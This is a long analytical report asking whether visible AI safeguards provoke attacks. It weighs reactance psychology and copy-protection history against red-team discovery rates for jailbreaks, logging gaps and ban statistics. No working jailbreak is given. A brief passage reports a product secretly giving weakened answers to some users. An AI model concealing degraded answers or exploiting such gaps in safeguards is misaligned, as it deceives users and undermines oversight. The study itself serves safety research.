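# Does Visible Restriction Provoke Attacks on AI Safeguards?

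## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as working instructions for a biological weapon or code for a cyberattack. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it. Users can usually tell when a safeguard takes effect, because the chatbot declines or a notice appears. Some users then give up, some take the request to another company's product, which is called displacement, and others look for a way past the safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past a safeguard. Circumvention is a broader term for getting around a restriction by any means, including switching products.

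This report asks whether people attack a restriction more often, or for longer, when they can see it. The same question comes up over copy protection, web filters and censorship, and the answer has practical consequences for AI developers. If open refusals provoke attacks, a developer may do better to restrict quietly or to explain more, but if they deter attacks, hiding them would lose that benefit.

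### How AI products restrict use

The most familiar safeguard is the trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests openly, in a reply the model writes itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that the risk of misuse is low. This developer trains the model on a written constitution that rules out help with large-scale harm.

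A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can let dangerous requests through or block harmless ones, which are called false positives, and developers choose which mistake to favour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Many of the people who are blocked therefore had no bad purpose, and any theory of how blocks provoke users has to cover them too.

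Fallback is gentler because the flagged request goes to a less capable model and the user still gets an answer. On Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets users choose whether to retry with a faster, weaker model while an extra safety check runs on their request. OpenAI promises that its coding tool Codex "will not silently switch models" through this control.

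Other measures apply to the user instead of the request. The developer in the safety case suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a version for businesses that build on its models. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily revokes access and the customer's software receives an error code. The customer can appeal.

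The last kind is hidden weakening, where the product gives a worse answer than it could and the user isn't told. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 for some requests about building advanced AI models, until an outcry led it to make the restriction visible, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

The relevant differences between these measures are whether the user can see that the safeguard has acted and whether the user gets a reason for the action.

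| Safeguard | Can the user see it act? | What explanation comes with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | Anything from a bare "no" to the rule and the reason for it |
| Blocking by a safety classifier | Usually, through a notice or an error | Often the general subject, seldom the exact trigger |
| Fallback | Yes, if the developer shows a notice | A short notice, with the restricted subjects on a help page |
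| Account suspension or ban | Yes | A notice or error code, often with a way to appeal |
| Hidden weakening | No | None |

Only visible safeguards can come with an explanation, because explaining a hidden one would reveal it. Visible safeguards often come with very little, and explained refusals, which give the rule or the reason behind it, are much rarer than visible ones. One of OpenAI's notices reads, in full, "This content can't be shown". Older ones mention "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity risk without identifying the messages responsible. On Fable 5, the classifiers also screen files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

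### From a block to harm

The claim that restriction provokes attack depends on a chain of events. First, a user notices a block, which gives them a motive or some information. The motive might be reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels is threatened or removed, or the user might just still want the answer. The information might be a hint about where the boundary lies. The user then makes more attempts than they would otherwise have made, some of them succeed, and some of those successes do harm.

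A restriction can fail to lead to a successful attack at any of several steps. If the safeguard is hidden, users have nothing to react to until someone discovers it. A user who is annoyed by a restriction may complain and leave without attacking it. A very annoyed amateur may try fifty times and fail, in which case the restriction did provoke attacks, but they only wasted the amateur's effort.

A jailbreak can work without giving an attacker anything new. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. By the company's account, then, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic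 scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Each band on the scale is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain goes in the lowest band regardless of its other scores. A simple count of successful jailbreaks would give it the same weight as one that opens up every dangerous subject.

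### The arithmetic of harm

More attempts, then, need not mean more harm. The relation is a multiplication:

Harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

Risk modellers use much the same structure. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts by the probability of success and the expected damage from a successful attempt. They average the probability of success over the time attackers are willing to put in. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. This split is useful here because a visible block could attract new attackers or lead existing ones to keep trying for longer.

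If a new safeguard cuts the success rate k-fold without changing the harm per success, it increases total harm only if attempts rise more than k-fold. In a hypothetical example, a product faces 10,000 attempts a month, and 2% of them, or 200, succeed. The developer then introduces a stricter, more conspicuous safeguard. Irritated users raise attempts to 13,000, but the success rate falls to 0.5%, so 65 succeed. The safeguard provoked more attempts, but harm still fell by about two-thirds. Because the success rate fell fourfold, attempts would have to exceed 40,000 a month for total harm to rise.

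If the success rate instead rises to 3%, perhaps because attackers have learned from the blocks where the boundary is, 13,000 attempts give 390 successes, nearly double the starting figure. At the old rate of 2%, the same number of attempts would have given 260. Most of the increase in this example therefore comes from what attackers learned, and a smaller part from the extra attempts their anger prompted.

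The dispute is about the number of attempts, which is also the factor that modellers handle most roughly. Clymer and colleagues assume that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year. An "attempt" in their model means more than two weeks of work by a novice towards large-scale harm, which is far narrower than a single prompt. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. If visible safeguards provoke people, the number of attempts instead depends on the safeguard being evaluated. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor, the answers varied much more for quantities such as attackers and attempts than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but the experts still agreed least about the kind of quantity on which the provocation claim depends.

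Anthropic acts as though the number of attacks can change. It charges for certain blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". That charge makes sense only if attackers make fewer attempts when each one costs more.

### When one discovery is enough

The multiplication treats each success as a separate event, but successful jailbreaks often aren't separate. Thousands of people can copy a technique that one person finds and posts. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no interest in misuse may find and share jailbreaks that novices with worse intentions then use. For a jailbreak that spreads this way, the important quantity is the chance that anyone finds it.

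If each of N independent attempts has a chance q of uncovering the jailbreak, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 in 100,000, again for illustration, the chance of a discovery in a month is about 9.5% with 10,000 attempts and about 12.2% with 13,000. At the higher rate, the average wait for the first discovery falls from ten months to a little under eight.

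The k-fold rule still holds almost exactly. If the safeguard also makes the jailbreak four times harder to find, 13,000 attempts have only a 3.2% chance of finding it, and attempts would have to roughly quadruple to return the risk to its original level.

The invented q is not far from rates that developers have measured. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had red-teamers, people who attack a system on its developer's behalf, try to break four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The oldest version yielded 13 in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000. Two later versions yielded 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000, each about one in 113,000. The newest yielded one in 198,000, so finding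 a vulnerability took about 3.7 times as many queries as in the oldest. The newest version also refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic than the oldest, 0.050% compared with 0.073%, so stronger protection does not have to mean blocking more users.

These counts are small, and a rate based on one discovery could easily be off by a factor of several. The rate also depends on who is looking. Experts outside the bounty programme used a lot of effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in one of the intermediate versions, where the programme's participants had found none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula in which every query has its own probability of success, and finds that the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities. Three thousand extra attempts by a skilled group are much more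 dangerous than the same number by bored teenagers, even though N is the same. One person's attempts are also hardly independent, because the hundredth builds on the first ninety-nine.

Harm can also come well after a jailbreak is discovered. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues let a universal jailbreak suddenly defeat all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold. A developer who fixes the vulnerability within a month prevents most of the damage. But this simulation, too, holds the rate of attempts constant after the jailbreak comes out.

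### Why the counts mislead

A developer checking whether a visible safeguard raised attacks will look first at the logs. These record blocks much more reliably than evasions, because the classifier mistakes a successful jailbreak for an ordinary conversation. In an extreme case, even the attempts can go unlogged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months an internal setting switched off both the blocking and the logging on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Anthropic learned what people had asked there only by running another model over the transcripts afterwards. That scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

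Hired attackers fill only part of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, and that results vary with the team's make-up, instructions and number of rounds.

Comparing products is also difficult, because the strictest ones tend to be the most capable and attackers want capability. Anthropic describes the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", and it gave Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. The weaker Opus 5 does not switch to another model on biology questions because it poses less risk there, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A comparison of these models would probably find more attacks where safeguards are tighter, even if no user minded the safeguards.

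Following one product over time avoids that problem but creates another, because developers keep retuning their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in testing. On a chart of blocked requests, that would look like a collapse in attacks, even though users had changed nothing. A more sensitive classifier would make attacks appear to rise.

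Account bans are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 update), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). It gives no reason for the last increase, which was nearly eightfold and could reflect more attacks, more users or wider detection. The total also includes bans for breaking rules on supported regions, which have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Over the last two half-years, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to over 10%. This may mean that Anthropic was banning more innocent people, though few banned users appeal.

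A cleaner test would hold the model and the classifier fixed and vary only what the user sees. A developer could randomly assign users to a bare notice, an explained refusal or a silent fallback. It could then count attempts in each group by running the same scanner over all the transcripts, and have graders judge how dangerous the answers that got through were. The count would still miss users who gave up and switched to a rival, and any harm they went on to do would be recorded elsewhere, if at all.

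## Reactance: when a ban makes the forbidden thing more attractive

Psychologists have run randomised experiments on restriction since the 1960s, using health messages, film labels and traffic laws rather than AI safeguards. Much of this work starts from the theory of reactance, which Jack Brehm published in 1966. In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues offered participants a record as a gift. Participants who learned that a particular record was unavailable, and had to pick another, rated the missing one as much more desirable. If users respond to a chatbot's refusals in the same way, the refusals create some of the demand for jailbreaks.

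### Brehm's theory

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, divide the theory into four steps. First, a person believes they have a certain freedom, meaning they know about it and feel able to use it. Second, something threatens or removes that freedom. Third, the person becomes motivated to get it back, and Brehm called this motivation reactance. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Engs and Hanson reported one in 1989, after the drinking age in the United States had risen from 18 to 21. College students who had become too young to drink legally drank more. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by watching or encouraging others who do the forbidden thing, or they can vent their anger on whoever imposed the restriction.

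On this account, a refusal provokes reactance only in people who thought they were free to ask. Someone who never expected a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent loses no freedom when it refuses. A security engineer who tested her company's code with a model yesterday and is blocked by a new classifier today has lost a freedom in Brehm's sense. False positives and newly tightened safeguards should therefore provoke more reactance than long-standing refusals on notorious subjects. Blocked users can also respond indirectly, by passing on somebody else's jailbreak even if they could never devise one themselves.

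Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the threatened freedom is important, when the threat is severe and when someone is clearly trying to influence the person. He also expected it to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but Rosenberg and colleagues find little research on this, and one of the few tests contradicted his prediction. Reading about a restriction on somebody else can also arouse reactance, though the bodily response comes later than when one's own freedom is restricted. An absurd refusal that spreads on social media could therefore annoy people who have never had a request blocked.

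Under Brehm's theory, people also mind a ban less if something else meets the same need. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) builds on this idea and recommends offering people another way to reach their goal instead of just telling them to stop. In one experiment it describes, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence once they had a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause. By this reasoning, falling back to a weaker model should provoke people less than a flat refusal, as long as the weaker model's answer is somewhat useful.

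### What the questionnaires measure

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Early experimenters inferred it from what people did, or from how attractive the forbidden thing became. Most researchers now follow Dillard and Shen, who proposed in 2005 that reactance consists of anger and negative thoughts, so closely intertwined that a questionnaire should measure both. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured both. Participants rated whether the message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. They also answered separate questions about whether the message had threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them.

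*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* notes that a meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this combination over rival measures. But Schumpe and Leander point out that Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, while the questionnaire records an emotion and some opinions. Motivation matters most for attacks on safeguards, because a person can be very irritated by a refusal and still not want to put effort into getting round it.

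### How large the effect is

In the usual experiment, everyone reads advice about something like drinking, but one group's version uses controlling words such as "must" and "should", while the other's uses softer ones such as "perhaps" and "maybe". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) combined 33 studies with 146 effect sizes. Messages that posed a greater threat to the reader's freedom produced more reactance (r = .20), including more anger (r = .21) and more negative thoughts (r = .17). Whether a message stressed gains or losses made practically no difference (r = −.02), so readers seem to object to pressure and not simply to a gloomy message.

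A correlation of .20 is small. The wording accounts for about 4% (.20 squared) of the variation in reactance between readers. With two groups of equal size, average reactance would differ by about 0.41 standard deviations. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the harsher version would be more reactant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

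Wording affects persuasion even less than it affects anger. Li and Shi found that angrier readers were less persuaded (r = −.23). If wording affected persuasion only through anger, multiplying the two correlations, .21 and −.23, would give an overall effect of about −.05, or a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Even this may overstate the effect, since some readers will have been angry because they already disagreed with the message.

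Results also vary widely around these averages. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Its findings broadly fit the theory, but results differed significantly between studies and depended on the type of sample and on participants' age and gender. Some people are also much more prone to reactance than others. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people with a strong general tendency to react. People who probe AI systems may be unusually fond of defying rules, so averages from students and patients are a poor guide to their behavior.

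These figures are hard to apply to safeguards for a more basic reason. Both groups in such an experiment read advice they were free to ignore, and nobody lost access to anything. The correlation of .20 is the effect of bossy wording compared with gentle wording, so it is most relevant to how a developer phrases a refusal, or how a film studio phrases an anti-piracy warning, and much less relevant to whether to refuse at all.

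### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Many studies find that people who face something they cannot change talk themselves into approving of it. Psychologists call this rationalisation, and it is the opposite of reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the certainty of a restriction determines which way people respond.

The first study involved 76 undergraduates, all of whom read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (a standardised coefficient of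 0.26, p = .04). Students who thought it was merely likely viewed them less favourably (−0.18, p = .06). Nearly all of the difference came from frequent drivers, whose coefficients were 0.41 when the law was certain and −0.40 when it was likely. Students who seldom drove showed neither response, which fits Brehm's view that people defend the freedoms they use.

The second experiment involved 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, others that there was a small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down, and a control group read about no ban. Half of the participants in each condition read about the United States and half about India. Those who read that a U.S. ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone while driving than the control group did. Those who read that it might be voted down attached more, and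 the effect was about the same whether the chance was small or reasonable. The Indian versions gave the same hints about political opposition but did not change attitudes significantly, so readers were not simply inferring from those hints whether the ban was a good idea.

Both experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. In the first, the resistance among drivers as a whole narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. There appears to be no published direct replication. The nearest test is *Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019), in which 109 students in Salzburg read about a campus environmental scheme. Some read that taking part was mandatory, some that it was mandatory for a six-month trial period, and the rest that it was voluntary. Neither mandatory version raised reactance significantly. This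 doesn't support the idea that provisional rules provoke more reactance, though the study was small and a mandatory trial leaves people less hope of escaping the rule than an undecided vote does.

Evidence is better for the other half of the claim, that people come to accept restrictions once they are in force. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which people rationalised changes more once they had taken effect, as San Franciscans did with a ban on plastic water bottles. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues also cite research on smoking bans in Switzerland, which gained acceptance over time where the rules were strict and were less accepted where they were lax. However, the theory behind rationalisation draws partly on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict, and a large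 replication across many laboratories contradicted the main prediction of a classic experiment in that field. Participants changed their attitudes whether or not they had acted by choice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. This weakens one explanation of the field results without casting doubt on the results themselves.

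Reactance also depends on attention. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants showed reactance only when the experimenters cued them to give the restriction their undivided attention. When nothing drew their attention to it, or when something did but other demands occupied their minds, they endorsed the restrictive policies and played down the lost freedom. This is the closest the psychological literature comes to a direct argument against conspicuous safeguards. A short notice that a user skims in the middle of other work should provoke less reactance than a long message that interrupts the work and dwells on what the user can't have.

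### Why a leaky safeguard might provoke more than a firm one

Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as uncertain if it exempts some people, might be repealed or is hard to enforce. Most AI safeguards meet at least one of these conditions. A model may decline a request in one conversation and answer it in the next, and users can read online about jailbreaks that have worked. If the theory applies to AI, people should resent such a safeguard more than one that nobody expects to get around.

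Brehm's later work on motivation leads to a similar prediction. As Schumpe and Leander explain it, people put in the least effort when a task is either very easy or impossible, and the most when it is difficult but feasible. Strengthening a weak safeguard might therefore draw more effort from attackers at first, but strengthening it further would make them give up. A developer whose safeguards were already strong would face no trade-off, because strengthening them would reduce both the number of attempts and their success rate.

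A user's reaction to a safeguard depends on how firm it looks. Laurin and colleagues suspect that perceived certainty matters much more than actual certainty, and they apply the idea to political uprisings. Citizens may put up with a regime that seems permanent until they learn that similar regimes have fallen. A widely shared jailbreak could have the same effect on users of every chatbot, even those it doesn't work on. Anthropic's newest classifiers failed so rarely in red-team tests that an ordinary user has almost no chance of beating them, but someone who has just read about a successful jailbreak would not believe that.

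All of this extrapolates from the experiments, which varied whether a law would pass and gave participants no chance to break it. A driver who hopes officials will vote down a ban has a reason to complain about it, whereas a user who hopes to get past a safeguard has a reason to keep trying. The two may well respond alike, but no one has tested whether they do.

Theorists also disagree about what happens after several blocks in a row. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that one threat to a person's freedom makes them more sensitive to the next, a pattern they call a reactive spiral. An older account, by Wortman and Brehm, holds that people who repeatedly fail to regain a freedom stop feeling reactance and become resigned. If a user is rephrasing a refused request for the fifth time, Siegel and Rosenberg's account predicts a sixth attempt, while Wortman and Brehm's predicts that the user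 will give up. A safeguard that occasionally gives partial answers would presumably delay resignation.

### Warning labels and forbidden fruit

Experiments on film and game ratings test visibility more directly, because the researchers add or remove the label without changing the product. In 1996, Bushman and Stack gave 360 college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented films and found that warning labels made the films more attractive. Researchers call this the forbidden-fruit effect, and they use the term "tainted fruit" when a label puts people off instead.

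Bushman later separated the effect of a warning from the effect of the information in it. A 2006 experiment, summarised in the blog post *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012), gave 900 people aged nine and over descriptions of programmes with a warning label, a label that gave information without advice, or no label. Warning labels attracted people of all ages to violent programmes, but information labels did not. Both labels were visible, so visibility alone cannot have caused the attraction. Participants reacted to being told what they ought to watch. A notice that says which subjects a model doesn't cover might similarly cause less trouble than one that lectures the user about asking.

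The effect depends heavily on how researchers present the label. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, noticed that most earlier experiments paired a sparse description of the product with a glaring label, such as Bushman's, which was in bold capitals between asterisks. They showed 657 Dutch pupils full-size covers of real DVDs and games, with the official age and content symbols in their normal size and place. On a ten-point scale, the pupils' ratings averaged 6.00 for products without an age symbol, 6.02 for products labelled suitable for their age and 6.01 for products they were too young for. Content warnings slightly lowered the ratings of nine- to eleven-year-olds, from 6.45 to 6.12. Even the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking showed no forbidden-fruit effect.

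The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size earlier studies had reported, so chance is unlikely to explain why this study found none. An earlier Dutch experiment paired the same symbols with short written descriptions and found that the symbols made games more attractive. The results probably differ because the materials in the later study were more realistic. Gosselt and colleagues suggest that pupils who can see a whole cover learn little from a small symbol on it, although some pupils may not have noticed the symbols at all.

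A chatbot's refusal is closer to the glaring label, since it often fills the entire reply. Unlike a label, it also withholds something. *Taming the white bear* describes a pilot study in which researchers gave 181 students candy and told some of them not to eat it. These students rated their sense of restriction at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 among students who got no instruction. Students told to eat the candy felt no more restricted than their own control group. A prohibition thus seems to feel like a loss of freedom even when an equally blunt command to do something does not. However, this study too measured how students felt, not what they did about it.

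### Control and goodwill

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, the economists Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had participants play a game for money in which an agent chose how much effort to make and a principal benefited from that effort. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents did less for a principal who imposed a minimum. When asked how the decision felt, most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Tighter control did not always benefit the principal more, because a minimum prevents the lowest effort but also reduces what willing agents would have given freely. In later experiments of this kind, a minimum that both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort.

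This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because the agents' choices had real consequences. But the agents could not break the minimum, so they retaliated by withholding voluntary effort. The equivalent among AI users would be a researcher who stops reporting the flaws she finds, or a customer who stops explaining what a request is for. Such losses could weaken a safeguard over time even if no blocked user ever attacked it. A firmer safeguard would not prevent these losses, since the agents lowered their effort even though the minimum was completely secure.

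### From annoyance to hours of work

Most of these experiments record what people feel or prefer a few minutes after reading something. In the few that record behaviour, the forbidden act is usually easy. Bensley and Wu found in 1991 that harshly worded messages against drinking led students to drink more than mildly worded ones did, but students could defy the messages just by having a drink. Getting a well-protected model to give dangerous help can take skilled people days or weeks. Their anger may fade long before they succeed, and none of these studies measured how long anger lasts when people keep failing to get past a barrier.

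The participants also differ from the attackers who worry developers most. A criminal who wants working attack code will want it whether or not the refusal is polite. Reactance is more likely to add attackers who would otherwise have accepted the refusal.

A small average effect could still add many attackers. Suppose that willingness to attack follows a bell curve among users, and that only the most willing 1% make an attempt. If a visible refusal raised everyone's willingness by 0.41 standard deviations, the size of the wording effect on reactance, the share making an attempt would nearly triple, to about 2.8%. If it raised willingness by only a tenth of a standard deviation, in line with the weaker effect on persuasion, the share would rise to about 1.3%. Neither increase would cancel the benefit of a safeguard that cut the success rate fourfold, if the new attackers were no more skilled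 or persistent than the existing ones.

Most people who attack safeguards out of annoyance would probably be less skilled, since being annoyed doesn't give them expertise. Security researchers and biologists are an exception. Their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for, so they get false positives more often than most users, and they know enough to make a serious attempt.

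## Copy protection: paying customers, pirates and console hobbyists

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what people can do with a digital work after buying it. A protected song may play only on devices registered to the buyer, and a protected game may not start until it has checked that the copy is genuine. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it a crime to supply tools meant mainly for breaking such locks. People have broken these locks for decades anyway, so copy protection provides a record of what people did about a restriction they disliked, which most reactance experiments lack.

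DRM affects three groups of people. It blocks paying customers from ordinary uses of things they own. In 2003, someone who bought a song from Apple's iTunes store could move it to any iPod in the household, but had trouble moving it to another computer. Pirates want the work for free, whether or not it has a lock. Hobbyists want to run their own software on a device they own, usually a games console, and attack the lock because it prevents this. AI safeguards affect three roughly similar groups: users whose harmless requests are blocked, users who want dangerous help, and tinkerers who want to see what the model can do.

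### Music: why removing a lock could reduce piracy

In theory, DRM could increase piracy without making anyone angry. *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) models listeners who choose between buying music legally and pirating it. Pirated files carry no DRM, so the restrictions burden only those who pay. *Study: Removing DRM May Reduce Piracy* (Tribbey, 2011) quotes Vernik on legal users who cannot even make backup copies: "Because of these inconveniences, some consumers choose to pirate."

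DRM also affects prices. Downloads with DRM are a poor substitute for CDs, so the sellers of each face limited competition. Without DRM, the two products become more alike, both sellers cut their prices, and some people who would have pirated the music buy it. The model also implies that copyright owners do not always gain when piracy falls, since they may be selling more music at lower prices.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a download costs 99 cents and its restrictions annoy a listener as much as paying another 30 cents would. Pirating the song is free but takes effort and brings some guilt and fear of a lawsuit. If the listener would pay less than $1.29 to avoid all that, they pirate the song. Removing the DRM lowers this threshold to 99 cents, and if competition then cuts the price by ten cents, it falls to 89 cents. Listeners who would pay between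 89 cents and $1.29 to avoid pirating switch to buying.

The result depends on the assumption that DRM does little to hinder pirates. If removing DRM also made piracy easier, by an amount worth more than 40 cents to each listener, piracy in this example would rise. The assumption was reasonable for music, because most CDs had no copy protection and one unprotected copy could supply the whole internet. It is much less reasonable for a safeguard that withholds something attackers cannot get elsewhere. The theory fits best where a chatbot refuses to give information that any search engine would find. Such a refusal wastes honest users' time and may send them to a less restricted model, but barely hinders a determined attacker.

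### What happened when the record labels dropped DRM

EMI surprised the industry by removing DRM from its entire catalogue in April 2007. The other three major labels, Sony, Universal and Warner, did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two years in between as a natural experiment. She tracked the monthly sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's online sales with the change in the other labels' sales. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all the labels equally.

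In Zhang's main estimate, dropping DRM raised EMI's digital sales by about 10%. Her alternative estimates ranged from 8% to 13%. The gain came from obscure music. Sales rose by 24% for albums that had sold fewer than 100,000 copies in their first three years, and by 30% for those that had sold fewer than 25,000. The journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a 40% gain for low sellers. Top sellers showed no significant change, but the estimate for them is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter.

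Zhang's explanation for these results is that people discovered unfamiliar artists once friends could share their songs, although the results are often taken to show that customers reward a company for trusting them. To test her explanation, she looked at artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with EMI and with other labels. When EMI dropped DRM, these artists' less popular albums on other labels also sold better. Relief from an annoying restriction cannot explain that increase, because those albums were still restricted.

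The pattern across genres doesn't fit the provocation theory either. If DRM had been pushing irritated customers into piracy, removing it should have brought back the most sales in the genres with the most piracy. Zhang found no significant change in sales of hip hop and R&B, which people pirated heavily, but a 28% rise for jazz and classical music, which they pirated much less. Hip hop listeners may just have been settled in their habits by 2007. Zhang also did not measure piracy, and she notes that it may have grown more than sales did. Her study is good evidence that a restriction can reduce a company's legitimate sales, but weak evidence about whether it creates attackers.

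### Games: restriction that pays

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Denuvo, a protection system that publishers have added to PC games since 2014. Many players dislike it and blame it for slowing games down. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. Crackers, who remove copy protection, cracked some of them within days and others only after months. Volckmann compared each game's revenue after a crack with his estimate of what it would have earned without one.

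A game lost about 20% of its total revenue if crackers succeeded in the week of release, 5% if they succeeded after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). Games earn most of their money early, so copy protection needs to last only about three months. After that, publishers could remove Denuvo at little cost, with "potential gains from consumers who strongly dislike DRM", according to Volckmann in heise online's *Games: Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

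The comparison is fair only if crackers did not break the protection on the most promising games first. Volckmann checked this and found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a crack appeared. His revenue figures are less reliable. Publishers seldom release sales data, so he inferred sales from the number of new Steam reviews, a method that by his own account overstates the fall in revenue.

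Because every game in the study had Denuvo, the results can't show how many customers the system drives away or how many crackers it attracts. A game without copy protection attracts no crackers because it has nothing to crack, but anyone can copy it on the day it comes out. A publisher that judged Denuvo by the number of attacks would therefore remove it and lose sales to piracy. AI developers could make the same mistake if they judged safeguards by the number of jailbreaks, since a model without safeguards would have no jailbreaks.

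### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo's protection then failed on a large scale. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that game pirates developed a new kind of bypass at the end of 2025. Over the following months, they made protected games available on the day of release, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. They bypassed the protection on Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before its official release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that they claim to have bypassed Denuvo in every game that uses it, except virtual reality games. By Volckmann's estimates, publishers were now exposed to the full 20% loss.

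Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, said in March 2026 that it was preparing stronger versions that would not slow games down. Players were doubtful, and in their own tests a cracked game performed better than the version on sale. Outlook Respawn describes a fear in piracy forums that only more intrusive protection could stop the new method. If so, paying customers would bear the extra burden, much as they do in the music model.

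The number of Denuvo cracks rose because pirates had found an easier way past it, so each crack took less work. Denuvo had not become more conspicuous or more annoying just before the bypasses spread. Anger at it may have kept some crackers interested over the years, but it doesn't explain the timing.

An anonymous cracker called voices38, who uses an older, slower method, also sped up during the summer and released five cracks on a single day in September. Denuvo sued over 26 games that month. Shortly afterwards, another cracking group, DenuvOwO, announced it was giving up. In *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, Sobiraj (2026) links the group's decision to Denuvo's attempt to identify voices38 through the courts.

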